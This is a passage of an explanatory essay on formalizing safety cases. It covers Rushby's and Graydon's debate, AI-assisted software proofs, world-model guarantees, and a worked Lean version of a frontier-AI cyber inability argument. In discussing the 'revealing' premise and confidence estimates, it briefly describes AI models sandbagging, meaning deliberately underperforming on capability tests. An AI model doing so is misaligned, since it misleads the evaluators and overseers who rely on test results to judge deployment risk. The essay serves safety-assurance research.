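The symbol `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and". `not defeated(h2)` means that s(CASP) cannot show that a defeater applies. If both pieces of evidence are in place and nobody has recorded a doubt, s(CASP) concludes that the system handles H2. If a reviewer adds `doubt(h2)`, s(CASP) no longer draws that conclusion until the authors resolve the doubt and add `answered(h2)`. s(CASP) can also explain its answers, so reviewers can trace a failed claim to the defeater responsible.

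This handles new information better than classical logic does, but it favors the developer when nobody has looked for doubts, because s(CASP) then finds none and accepts the claim. In PVS, the author would have to state as a premise that no doubts remain, and reviewers could then question that premise.

### Formal proof as evidence

In Rushby's fuller example, formal verification eliminates H1. The top-level argument contains a `good_doc` axiom for the document that reports the proof, rather than the proof itself, and it treats the fault tree analyses the same way. A proof about software can therefore support a premise even if nobody has formalized the rest of the safety case.

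Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size, Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

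The guarantee is that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions under which it holds:

- The program starts from one of 239 specified entry points.
- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs in a single thread, with all the library code it needs built in.
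- The processor uses the RISC-V instruction set and behaves as the model describes.
- Linux behaves as modeled, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

Suppose an AI developer cites one of these proofs to support the claim that its model weights will not leave the server. Murphy and colleagues' template for evidence from formal analysis also requires the formal model to represent the real system and the formal property to express the intended one. Neither condition is met here without further argument. The server probably has an x86 or Arm processor, and its software probably runs in many threads. The property is also much narrower than the claim, since a thief with a stolen password could take the weights without exploiting a memory error. The proof rules out one way the weights could leave, and the safety case needs other premises for the rest.

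Newer projects have reduced the mismatch with real machines. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program on x86. The proof covers the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't undermine it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties for the unmodified reference software for the Signal messaging protocol, as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that reviewers have to trust.

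Those lines now need most of the attention. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI model formalize a software package and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that the fixes do not show that the software is correct.

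### Can proofs about a model of the world carry AI safety claims?

A more ambitious proposal would use formal proof for claims near the top of the safety case. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or that it does so with at least a certain probability. With ε for the highest acceptable probability of harm, the resulting argument is:

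1. In the world model, the AI system causes harm with probability at most ε.
2. The world model does not understate the probability of harm.
3. Therefore, the AI system causes harm with probability at most ε.

The verifier establishes line 1. Line 2 is a bridge premise, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone could justify it.

Critics point out that processors are unusually easy to model because manufacturers build them to a published instruction set. Nobody has a comparable description of human cells, financial markets or how people respond to persuasion, yet many of the harms people fear from AI involve them. The 2026 software proofs provide little support for line 2, since they concern systems that engineers designed to be predictable. They do weaken the separate objection that formal verification costs too much to be practical.

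Even engineered systems can violate the assumptions of a proof. Engineers may prove that a fault-tolerant system keeps working as long as its components fail only in certain ways, and separately estimate how likely that assumption is to hold. According to Rushby, many such systems fail because their components fail in ways the designers' assumptions did not cover. He still favors formally verifying these systems because it forces engineers to state their assumptions precisely, which makes an optimistic estimate harder to hide.

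Defenders of the approach answer that a world model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. If the model allows everything that could really happen, a proof that no allowed outcome is harmful also applies to the real world, even if the model includes some outcomes that could not happen. Developers could start with narrow tasks, such as balancing supply and demand on a power grid. They could also prove a guarantee for one component and use it as an assumption in the proof for the next.

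This answer is logically correct, but allowing more outcomes in the model makes safety harder to prove. If the model allows a power grid to fail whatever the AI system does, no proof of safety is possible. Developers then have to exclude some outcomes, and they need evidence that those outcomes can't happen. They may have that evidence for a narrow task with well-understood equipment. But for a general-purpose AI system that deals with millions of people, there is no complete list of possible outcomes to check the model against, which is the problem Rushby left unresolved in `allhazards`.

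## How many faults in safety cases are faults of logic

PVS or Lean can reject a safety case whose conclusion does not follow from its premises. How much this helps depends on how often real safety cases have this fault. One small study suggests that they rarely do, and that most of their faults concern what the words mean or whether the evidence is relevant to the claim.

### Fallacies in three published safety cases

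In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, tested the hypothesis that fallacies are common in safety arguments. One of them was Holloway, whose example Rushby later formalized. They found eight published arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow:

- **Flight levels:** a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. The researchers read the nine pages in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).
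- **Unified airspace:** a preliminary case for putting European air traffic under one organization. They read two pages of GSN.
- **Waste storage:** a 22-page case, in bulleted prose, for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation for at least ten million years.

Two of the researchers read all three cases independently and marked the passages where the reasoning seemed faulty. They then compared their marks and agreed on which to keep. They took the names of the faults from a textbook by the philosopher T. Edward Damer.

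| Fault | Flight levels | Unified airspace | Waste storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Red herring | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hasty generalization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29** | **14** | **2** | **45** |

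"Using the wrong reasons" means supporting a claim with premises that have no bearing on it. One claim in the flight-level case, for example, is that there is enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design is valid. Three of the four premises given for this claim state only that somebody has specified various aspects of the training. A fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has some property because each part has it. One argument in the unified-airspace case covers each region separately and leaves out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region.

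The total of 45 overstates the variety of the faults. Fifteen of the 16 "wrong reasons" are the same inference, repeated throughout the flight-level case. Counting it once leaves 31 faults.

Before they compared notes, the two readers had only 8 of the 45 faults in common. One reason is that one reader stopped marking the repeated inference after a few instances, but even if that inference is counted once, they shared only 5 of 31. In the flight-level case, each reader found two different ambiguous passages that the other had not marked. In the waste-storage case, one reader found no faults. A third reader would probably have found faults that both had missed.

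### What a proof assistant would have caught

A formal fallacy is a flaw in the pattern of an argument that remains visible when meaningless symbols replace the words. An example is "if the system is safe, it passes the tests; it passes the tests; therefore it is safe". A proof assistant rejects this argument whatever "safe" means. Graydon pointed out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) that none of the seven kinds of fault in the table is strictly formal. The readers could have recorded formal fallacies, since Damer's textbook includes them. Greenwell and colleagues later left them out of their own list of 33 fallacies because a machine can check purely deductive arguments.

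The notation partly explains why the readers found none. An author can misuse an "if … then" only after writing one down, and GSN diagrams mostly place evidence under a claim without stating the rule that connects them. As deductions, nearly all such steps are invalid as written, including the good ones. Formalizing the three cases would therefore have had effects that a count of formal fallacies leaves out:

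| Effect of formalization | Faults affected | All instances | Repeated inference counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof assistant rejects a rule of inference the author stated | None | 0 | 0 |
| The list of used premises omits the irrelevant material | Red herrings | 5 | 5 |
| The author has to write down a doubtful bridge premise | Wrong reasons, wrong conclusions, hasty generalizations, composition | 25 | 11 |
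| Varies with what is missing | Omitted evidence | 5 | 5 |
| None that a machine would report | Ambiguous language | 10 | 10 |

The airspace argument shows how a bridge premise can expose a fault. To get from the regions to the whole, the author would have to add

(∀r SafeRegion(r)) → SafeAirspace,

which means that if every region is safe, so is the airspace. A reviewer who reads this line may well think of handovers between regions. But the kernel accepts the line as readily as any other axiom. Graydon gives the example of an author who simply asserts that if engineers have reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests, the software will meet its deadlines. The fault is then a false premise, and only a person can recognize it.

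Red herrings are the closest to being automatically detectable, because they don't appear in the list of premises the proof uses. An author can defeat this check by writing a rule that uses the irrelevant statement, which turns the red herring into another doubtful bridge premise.

Whether formalizing a safety case would expose omitted evidence depends on what the author left out. In the waste-storage case, the authors claim to treat uncertainties conservatively but give no evidence for this. Rushby's scheme would expose that gap, because each such claim needs a document that a reviewer has approved. The authors also describe how a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyze, but they don't mention any that the panel rejected. A formal version of the argument could be complete and valid without that information.

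An argument can remain ambiguous after it is formalized. Graydon illustrates this with a fictional business called the Desert Bank. Banks are next to rivers, and the Desert Bank is a bank, so a program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Each premise is true in some sense of "bank", but the program uses one symbol for both senses. Someone translating the prose into symbols might notice the problem when deciding whether to use one symbol or two, but the software doesn't require them to consider it.

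The need for a bridge premise is also weak evidence of a fault, because good arguments need one too. Graydon describes a householder who opens her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. Her reasoning has the same form as "we know of no other hazards, so there are none", which is a fallacy if nobody has looked for any. The two differ in how thorough the search was. One of the two readers marked a passage in the waste-storage case as an argument from ignorance, but both later agreed that the reasoning was acceptable. A proof assistant would have rejected that passage until someone added a bridge premise, just as it would a fallacious one.

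Two people found no formal fallacies in 33 pages, which doesn't show that safety cases are free of them. Nobody noticed the contradiction in Gödel's 1970 premises for decades, and a contradiction between distant parts of a long document is easy to miss. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges*. The two readers saw only short extracts or self-contained texts, where contradictions are easier to spot.

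### Graydon's case against formal arguments

Patrick Graydon, then at Mälardalen University in Sweden, asked whether anyone had shown that formalizing safety arguments is worth the effort. He searched four digital libraries for papers on formal safety and security arguments and selected 20 of 72 candidates, ranging from formal rules for drawing GSN diagrams to arguments written entirely in symbolic logic. For each paper, he recorded which benefits its authors claimed and what evidence they gave. He worked alone and looked at no more than 60 results per search, so he may have missed some proposals.

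Six of the twenty papers claimed or implied that machine checking justifies more confidence in a safety case's conclusion, and none offered substantial evidence for this. Eleven proposed putting some or all of an argument's content into symbolic logic, but only one of these tried to show that the errors a machine could catch actually occur. It cited a study by Greenwell and colleagues in which the 45 faults are informal. According to Graydon, only Rushby openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

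Graydon objects more generally that deduction can't remove the uncertain step. Most safety arguments, he observes, reason that if the developers looked for hazards adequately and manage the ones they found, they manage all hazards acceptably. Rushby's version makes the argument valid by adding the premise that they identified every hazard. But the evidence for that premise is still that people looked carefully, so the uncertain inference is now from that evidence to the premise. Reviewers can question the premise separately, though Graydon would ask for evidence that this makes their review more effective.

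Formalization can also make a safety case harder for its readers to understand. Managers use a safety case when they consider changing how people operate a system, and engineers use it when they modify the design. Many of them never learned formal logic. If they misunderstand the argument and make a greater number of dangerous mistakes than machine checking prevents, formalization makes the system less safe. Graydon's survey contains a few hints that this concern is realistic. Some industrial partners of one research group saw no use in the formal part of a security argument and wanted to go straight to the informal part. Another group generated safety arguments automatically from proofs and found that the results were far too detailed.

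These are anecdotes, and Graydon doesn't claim to have measured the effect. He proposes measuring it by giving some readers a formal argument and others an informal version, then comparing how fast they read and how much they understand. The readers should come from the professions that use safety cases, because testing only computer scientists would miss the people he is worried about.

### Would machine checking free reviewers for harder questions?

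The 2010 paper by Rushby that Graydon criticizes already contains the main answer to him. Expert reviewers are scarce, and a machine that checks the deductive steps leaves them more time for the steps that need judgment. Rushby suggests imagining a correct safety case that has been changed slightly so that the argument no longer works, and asking how confident we are that a human reviewer would notice. He cites the findings of Greenwell and colleagues as a reason for doubt.

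The study does support doubts about human reviewers, since each of its two readers missed much of what the other found. But they disagreed about relevance, ambiguity and missing evidence, which a machine can't judge either. Evidence that deductive checks take up much of a reviewer's time would support machine checking more directly, but the study did not measure this.

Other reports suggest that reviewers spend their time badly. A practitioner told Rushby that regulators without a strong safety culture might accept almost any safety case after probing minor details. Yu and colleagues, citing the safety engineer Tim Kelly, write that reviewers may have to search hundreds of pages to find out what the argument is, and can end up commenting on its presentation. An argument whose steps are all explicit would spare them the searching, provided they can read the notation.

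Graydon replies that reviewers can't judge the premises separately from the proof. Suppose engineers measured how long a software task takes, assuming nothing interrupts it. That assumption is false of the system in general. It may still be harmless if a later step of the argument allows extra time for interruptions, but it is dangerous if no step does. A reviewer who sees only the premise can't tell which is the case.

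Graydon reports that Rushby later suggested reviewers could explore the argument with the software, for example by removing an assumption to see where the proof fails. This would show them which parts of the argument depend on the timing figure. Graydon objects that removing assumptions doesn't help with matters of degree, because the proof breaks whether the figure is wrong by 1% or by half. A partial remedy is to change the number instead of deleting the premise. If the proof still goes through with a limit of 300 microseconds in place of 250, the reviewer knows there is some margin. Changing the number works only for premises that contain one, so it wouldn't work for "The training design is valid."

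Simple experiments could settle much of the dispute. Graydon proposes asking one group of volunteers to look only for informal fallacies and another to look for formal ones as well. Researchers could use the difference in time to estimate how much work a machine would save, and count the formal fallacies the second group missed to see how many more a machine could catch. Greenwell and colleagues planned a related trial in which students and professional engineers, some of them using the taxonomy, would review arguments with randomly inserted fallacies. According to Graydon, it was still unknown in 2015 how well human reviewers spot formal fallacies in safety arguments.

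Verifying software is a separate task from checking a safety case's argument. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. More proofs of this kind would give safety cases better evidence, but authors could still draw the wrong conclusions from it. The taxonomy of Greenwell and colleagues includes a fallacy called oversimplification, which means citing results about a model without showing that the model matches the real system.

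### What language models find in prose

Language models can review a safety case without formalizing it. In an early test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to look for defeaters in two assurance cases for which human analysts had already written some. One covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other is a fragment about whether a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

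The model received one claim at a time and was told to act as a safety analyst, but was given no examples or description of the system. Two researchers compared its answers with the analysts' defeaters. In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 in all, or about 14%. The researchers mostly agreed on what counted as a match, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

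When Gohar and Lutz asked for more defeaters in the drone case, GPT-3.5 contributed five realistic ones that the analysts had overlooked. They included repeated evasive maneuvers, for instance when birds attack the drone, and a failed component that drains the battery. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as doubts about the budget. The match rates don't reflect the time analysts would spend discarding these. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so its misses are weak evidence of what they can do.

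GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. In the collider, controllers withdraw permission for the beam when they detect the loss of a 10 MHz signal. GPT-3.5 did not question whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the human analysts did, because a similar signal from elsewhere could keep the controllers from detecting the loss.

Formalization could help here. To prove that the controllers withdraw permission whenever they should, an author needs a premise such as "if the permit loop is broken, the controllers detect no 10 MHz signal". The proof fails without this premise, so the author can discover that it is missing without thinking of the stray signal. Someone still has to question whether the premise is true, and that may be easier for a language model when the premise is explicit.

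By 2025, Yu and colleagues were testing models on more of the reviewer's job. They rewrote established review criteria for GSN diagrams as rules using logical predicates. They then prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with these rules and assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

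The three numerical measures were the coherence, usefulness and informativeness of the reviews. A review can score well on all three and still miss a serious fault, so the ranking doesn't show what share of faults a model catches. The prompts include logical notation, but a language model applies the rules by reading them, and no kernel checks that it has applied them correctly.

Language models and proof assistants therefore tend to find different faults. GPT-3.5 could suggest that birds might disturb a drone's flight because it had learned something about drones. A proof assistant has no such knowledge and would accept a safety case which assumes that nothing ever disturbs the flight. A language model may overlook a contradiction between two definitions hundreds of pages apart, so its failure to report one does not guarantee that there is none. A model finder can guarantee that the premises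 are consistent by producing a situation that satisfies all of them.

The methods can also be used together on the same case. If a language model suggests that birds may force a drone to fly for longer, an engineer can delete the premise that the flight will take no longer than planned and rerun the proofs. The proofs that fail show which safety claims relied on that premise and need another argument.

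## A worked example: the argument that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

Formalizing a safety case mostly means writing down its bridge premises. Inability arguments are a convenient place to try this for AI because their structure is simple. The premise is that the AI system could not cause the harm even without safeguards, and the conclusion is that deploying it is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out such an argument for cyberattacks, as a template for developers to fill in for a particular model. They wrote that developers at the time largely relied on inability arguments, stated or unstated.

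The top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer lists threats, which the template calls risk models. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI system helps a technical person with no security expertise match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer chooses proxy tasks that should predict it, in this case capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. If the scores stay below the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the AI system can't give this kind of help.

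Goemans and colleagues present their argument in prose and diagrams. The formal version below is an illustration, not their work, and it simplifies their template considerably.

### From test results to a proof

In one line, the argument is "the model failed every proxy test, so it is safe to deploy". In Lean, the vocabulary and the only premise are:

```
axiom AISystem : Type
axiom Threat   : Type
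axiom tested   : AISystem
axiom deployed : AISystem

axiom Listed     : Threat → Prop
axiom Passed     : AISystem → Threat → Prop
axiom Acceptable : AISystem → Prop

axiom results : ∀ h, Listed h → ¬ Passed tested h
```

`Passed x h` means that system x reached the threshold on the proxy test for threat h. `Acceptable x` means that deploying x poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The desired conclusion is `Acceptable deployed`.

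The conclusion does not follow, because nothing in the premise connects test results with risk. The premise is consistent with a situation with two objects, one AI system and one threat, in which the threat is on the list, the system failed the test for it, and deploying the system is still unacceptable.

The missing connection runs through what the system can do. `CanNow x h` means that x can carry out threat h, or help someone to do so, as it stands at the end of testing. `CanLater x h` means that it can do so at some point during deployment. With these two predicates, five bridge premises complete the argument:

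```
axiom CanNow   : AISystem → Threat → Prop
axiom CanLater : AISystem → Threat → Prop

axiom enough    : (∀ h, ¬ CanLater deployed h) → Acceptable deployed
axiom stable    : ∀ h, ¬ CanNow deployed h → ¬ CanLater deployed h
axiom same      : deployed = tested
axiom revealing : ∀ h, Listed h → CanNow tested h → Passed tested h
axiom complete  : ∀ h, Listed h
```

Only `enough` mentions acceptable risk. If it came last, the two-object countermodel would survive the other four premises, so it is more informative to add it first and work backward from the conclusion:

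| Premise added | In words | A countermodel that remains |
|---|---|---|
| `enough` | If the deployed system can never carry out a threat, its risk is acceptable | The system gains a dangerous ability after release |
| `stable` | What the deployed system cannot do now, it will not be able to do later | The developer tests one version and deploys a more capable one |
| `same` | The deployed system is the tested system | The system has the ability but fails the test |
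| `revealing` | If the tested system could carry out a listed threat, it would pass the test for it | The system can carry out a threat that is not on the list |
| `complete` | Every threat is on the list | None |

Lean now accepts a proof:

```
theorem conclusion : Acceptable deployed :=
  enough (fun h =>
    stable h (fun able =>
      results h (complete h)
        (revealing h (complete h) (same ▸ able))))
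```

The proof starts from an arbitrary threat h and supposes that the deployed system can carry it out now:

1. The tested system can carry it out too, by `same`.
2. The threat is on the list, by `complete`.
3. The tested system therefore passed the test for it, by `revealing`. This contradicts `results`.
4. So the deployed system cannot carry out h now, and by `stable` it will not be able to later.
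5. This holds for every threat, so by `enough` the risk is acceptable.

The proof depends on all six premises, because removing any one of them allows a countermodel again. The premises are also consistent, because they all hold in a case with one system, one test and one threat, where the system fails the test, can never carry out the threat and poses acceptable risk.

### What the published template says about each premise

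| Premise | In the template |
|---|---|
| `complete` | Stated in a weaker form |
| `revealing` | Stated, and divided into further claims |
| `same` | Omitted from the main text |
| `stable` | Implied at most, through plans for monitoring and withdrawal |
| `enough` | Implied, with the level of acceptable risk left to others |

Developers who use the template have to justify their choice of threats, but they don't need a complete list. They should evaluate at least the "easiest" threats, which require the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI system can't manage those, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely that another area is of high concern. `complete` is therefore stronger than anything they assert. A more faithful premise would be:

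```
axiom covered : ∀ h, ∃ k, Listed k ∧ (CanNow tested h → CanNow tested k)
```

This means that for every threat h, the list includes a threat k that the system could carry out if it could carry out h. The conclusion still follows, with a slightly longer proof. Reviewers would then have to ask whether the listed threats are the easiest for an AI system. A ranking based on human attackers may not fit, since a model might write malware that would challenge an expert and still fail at something an apprentice finds easy.

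`revealing` receives most of the template's attention. The example uses two sets of tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues count the tasks as adequate if failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the threat is of no concern. This wording has two readings:

```
fails both suites         →  cannot carry out the threat
fails at least one suite  →  cannot carry out the threat
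```

The second premise is stronger. It is plausible if an attacker needs help with both skills, but the template describes the threat once as discovery "and" exploitation and once as discovering "or" exploiting. Anyone who writes the argument in Lean therefore has to choose between the two premises. The weaker one is enough as long as the AI system fails both suites. If a later version learned to find vulnerabilities but not to exploit them, the developer could claim inability only with the stronger premise.

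The developer must also show that the testers drew out everything the model can do. The testers may have put too little effort into prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples), or the model may have sandbagged (deliberately underperformed). Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but they included it in their template. Fine-tuning the model on successful solutions is evidence against both problems, but it isn't conclusive, because some attackers have better examples, such as a government with a private database of vulnerabilities. The template assumes without evidence that nothing else important would make the score misleadingly low.

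The main text has no separate claim that the tested system is the deployed one. It uses the phrase "the AI system" for both. The two can easily differ. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. Exact identity is more than the argument needs, though. It would be enough that the deployed system can do nothing dangerous that the tested system could not:

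```
axiom no_gain : ∀ h, CanNow deployed h → CanNow tested h
```

Nothing in the template corresponds directly to `stable`. The developer instead promises to watch for new threats, revise the safety case when the situation changes and take the system offline in an emergency. This is a different argument, because it allows dangerous abilities to appear and relies on the developer to react in time. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may occur faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. They also note that nobody can effectively recall a model once outsiders have copies of it. Other kinds of safety case also need a premise about change over time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, relies on the claim that the AI system will not become significantly less honest during deployment.

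The template leaves the acceptable level of risk to be decided elsewhere, since that level also depends on the AI system's benefits. But `enough` can fail whatever level is chosen. The template measures help by whether it raises an attacker to a higher level of skill. An AI system could leave everyone at the same skill level and still let existing criminals attack a hundred times as many targets. Goemans and colleagues list the scale and frequency of attacks as a subject for further research. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a shorter sketch of an inability case, with a disclaimer that such a case may be neither sufficient nor sound.

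### The branch for novel attacks

Developers can't list and test for kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. The template handles these separately, with a claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. As evidence, it cites a monitoring system, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the AI system offline. Feakins and colleagues criticize this step for lacking an argument.

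Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had supplied an argument for illustration, with invented numbers:

1. Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection.
3. The developer takes the AI system offline within 1 day of the safety claim becoming false.
4. These activities follow one another without delay.
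5. Therefore, detecting a novel attack and taking the system offline takes at most 7 days.

Barrett and colleagues include line 4, a bridge premise, because the first three lines do not imply line 5. If two days pass between detection and the start of the update, the shutdown may come on day 9.

A further step is the inference that a novel attack using AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over 7 days, because no past novel attack caused losses of more than $1 billion in the 7 days after its detection. Barrett and colleagues add a premise to justify this inference from past attacks to AI-enabled ones, but the 7 days in line 5 include the time before detection, whereas the historical 7 days begin with detection. A past attack that did most of its damage before detection would therefore not count against the historical claim. An author who had to define both periods in Lean would probably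 notice the difference, but encoding "over 7 days" as a single uninterpreted predicate would hide it.

Barrett and colleagues don't present this as a strong argument. They point out that it considers only financial harm and add the defeater that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure.

### What "capable" and "safe" leave open

`CanNow` and `Acceptable` are uninterpreted predicates, and people use the corresponding English words in different ways. According to *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, people usually answer "it depends" when asked what it means for AI to be safe. Lee and colleagues report that organizations use even technical terms differently, so two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim".

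*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* proposes that a safety claim has a meaning only once it specifies the system, its use, the threats and the assumptions. It describes a charity whose AI agent handles donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. People might draw four different claims from this:

- **Observation:** no leak occurred in these tests.
- **Evaluation:** the model passed the test suite.
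- **Generalization:** the system will not leak donor information in deployment.
- **Impossibility:** the system cannot leak donor information.

An inability argument needs a claim of the last kind, but tests supply only the first two. Even the step to the third is uncertain. If the tests were a perfectly random sample of real use, 10,000 clean results would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a leak in about 3 of every 10,000 uses, or about 300 in a million. An attacker who searches for weaknesses will cause leaks more often than a random user.

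The cyber template is more precise than this complaint might suggest, because it specifies which attacker the AI system must not help, with which tasks, and up to which level of skill. A formalizer could turn this into a definition of `CanNow`, which would also have to stay the same throughout the argument. In their checklist for developers, Barrett and colleagues describe a safety case in which "uplift", meaning the help an attacker gets from AI, has a stricter sense in the upper claims than in the claims that support them. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in Graydon's Desert Bank example.

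Other critics doubt that developers can make such claims precise enough. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that applying safety engineering methods to a highly capable AI system immediately raises difficult scientific questions. Long says these are the questions of agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering intended use rather than attacks.

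All three steps are difficult for the cyber template. The model's weights may be harmless by themselves but dangerous when an attacker builds them into an agent with extra tools, so the choice of boundary can change whether `same` is true. A general-purpose model has no narrow set of operating conditions, and a safety case about misuse can't cover only intended use. Lean can't check any of this because `deployed` is only a name.

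Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases present a system as safe because its developer found no problem when it was ready for release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and for which tests are only one part of the argument. The objection doesn't affect the logic of the five-premise proof, but it does suggest that developers need better support for `revealing` and `stable` than a set of low scores. For instance, a developer that had kept dangerous material out of the training data would have a reason, independent of the tests, to expect the model to lack the capability.

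Defenders of safety cases concede much of this. Goemans and colleagues write that their template doesn't guarantee safety, and that coping with uncertainty about completeness may be the approach's central problem. They still expect imperfect safety cases to make decisions more rigorous and to expose exactly where people disagree. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Clymer says, for example, that thinking about safety cases draws attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment. OpenAI says rigorous safety cases for AI are hard to write because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

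The formal version partly supports the defenders. Someone who thinks the threat list is too short and someone who suspects sandbagging both reject the conclusion, and they can now point to the different lines they dispute. But *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the concern that people assigned to argue for safety will reason toward the answer they want. A proof assistant does not prevent this. The five bridge premises are in the argument because the proof failed without them, not because anyone had found evidence for them.

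### How much confidence the proof supports

Suppose that reviewers are certain of the test results and 95% confident in each of the five bridge premises. The doubts add up to 25%, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 75% likely. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is slightly higher:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If the doubts overlap completely, so that all five premises are true together or false together, the probability that they are all true is 95%. The conclusion may also be true when a premise is false. For example, the list of threats may omit one that the AI system couldn't carry out anyway. The 75% is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the conclusion is true, and it doesn't mean there is a 25% chance of unacceptable risk.

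`revealing` covers one test for each listed threat. With twenty threats and 99% confidence in each test, the guarantee for this premise alone is 80%. The doubts probably overlap, because a model that sandbags on one test may well do so on the others. Multiplying the twenty figures as if they were independent would then overstate the chance that some test is misleading and ignore that one cause could undermine all of them.

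Barrett and colleagues apply both calculations, which they take from Assurance 2.0, to the seven-day shutdown argument. The argument has seven uncertain components: three links from evidence to a claim and four bridge premises. They first assume confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three links, and some doubt about the bridge premises. The doubts then add up to more than 100%, so adding them gives no guaranteed minimum confidence in the conclusion, while multiplying the confidence levels gives about 20%. By either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard, and the argument is only a small part of a full safety case.

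Barrett and colleagues say that the sum assumes independent premises, but the lower limit holds however the doubts are related. The sum is exact when no two premises can be false together, which is different from independence. They also treat the conclusion as true only if every premise is true, which turns the lower limit into an estimate. Some of the very low figures they report come from that assumption.

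One worry is that thorough safety cases will score worse, since every additional claim adds some doubt. But if a shorter case reaches its conclusion only by omitting a premise, it is invalid, so the guarantee does not apply to it and its higher score means little. The doubt about that premise exists whether or not it is written down. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to raise the figures by hand when a case takes smaller and better-justified steps, but the result then depends partly on who makes the adjustment.

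Someone also has to supply the initial probabilities. Barrett and colleagues experimented with using language models in place of human experts in a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for combining expert estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate. Barrett and colleagues also cite a study that interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

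Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because a number would suggest more rigor than is currently possible. Their claims are either true or false, and they leave probabilities to future work. Clymer and colleagues include probabilities in some of their claims. In their framework, developers argue that each part of an AI system has an acceptably low probability of causing an unacceptable outcome by itself, then argue the same about interactions between the parts.

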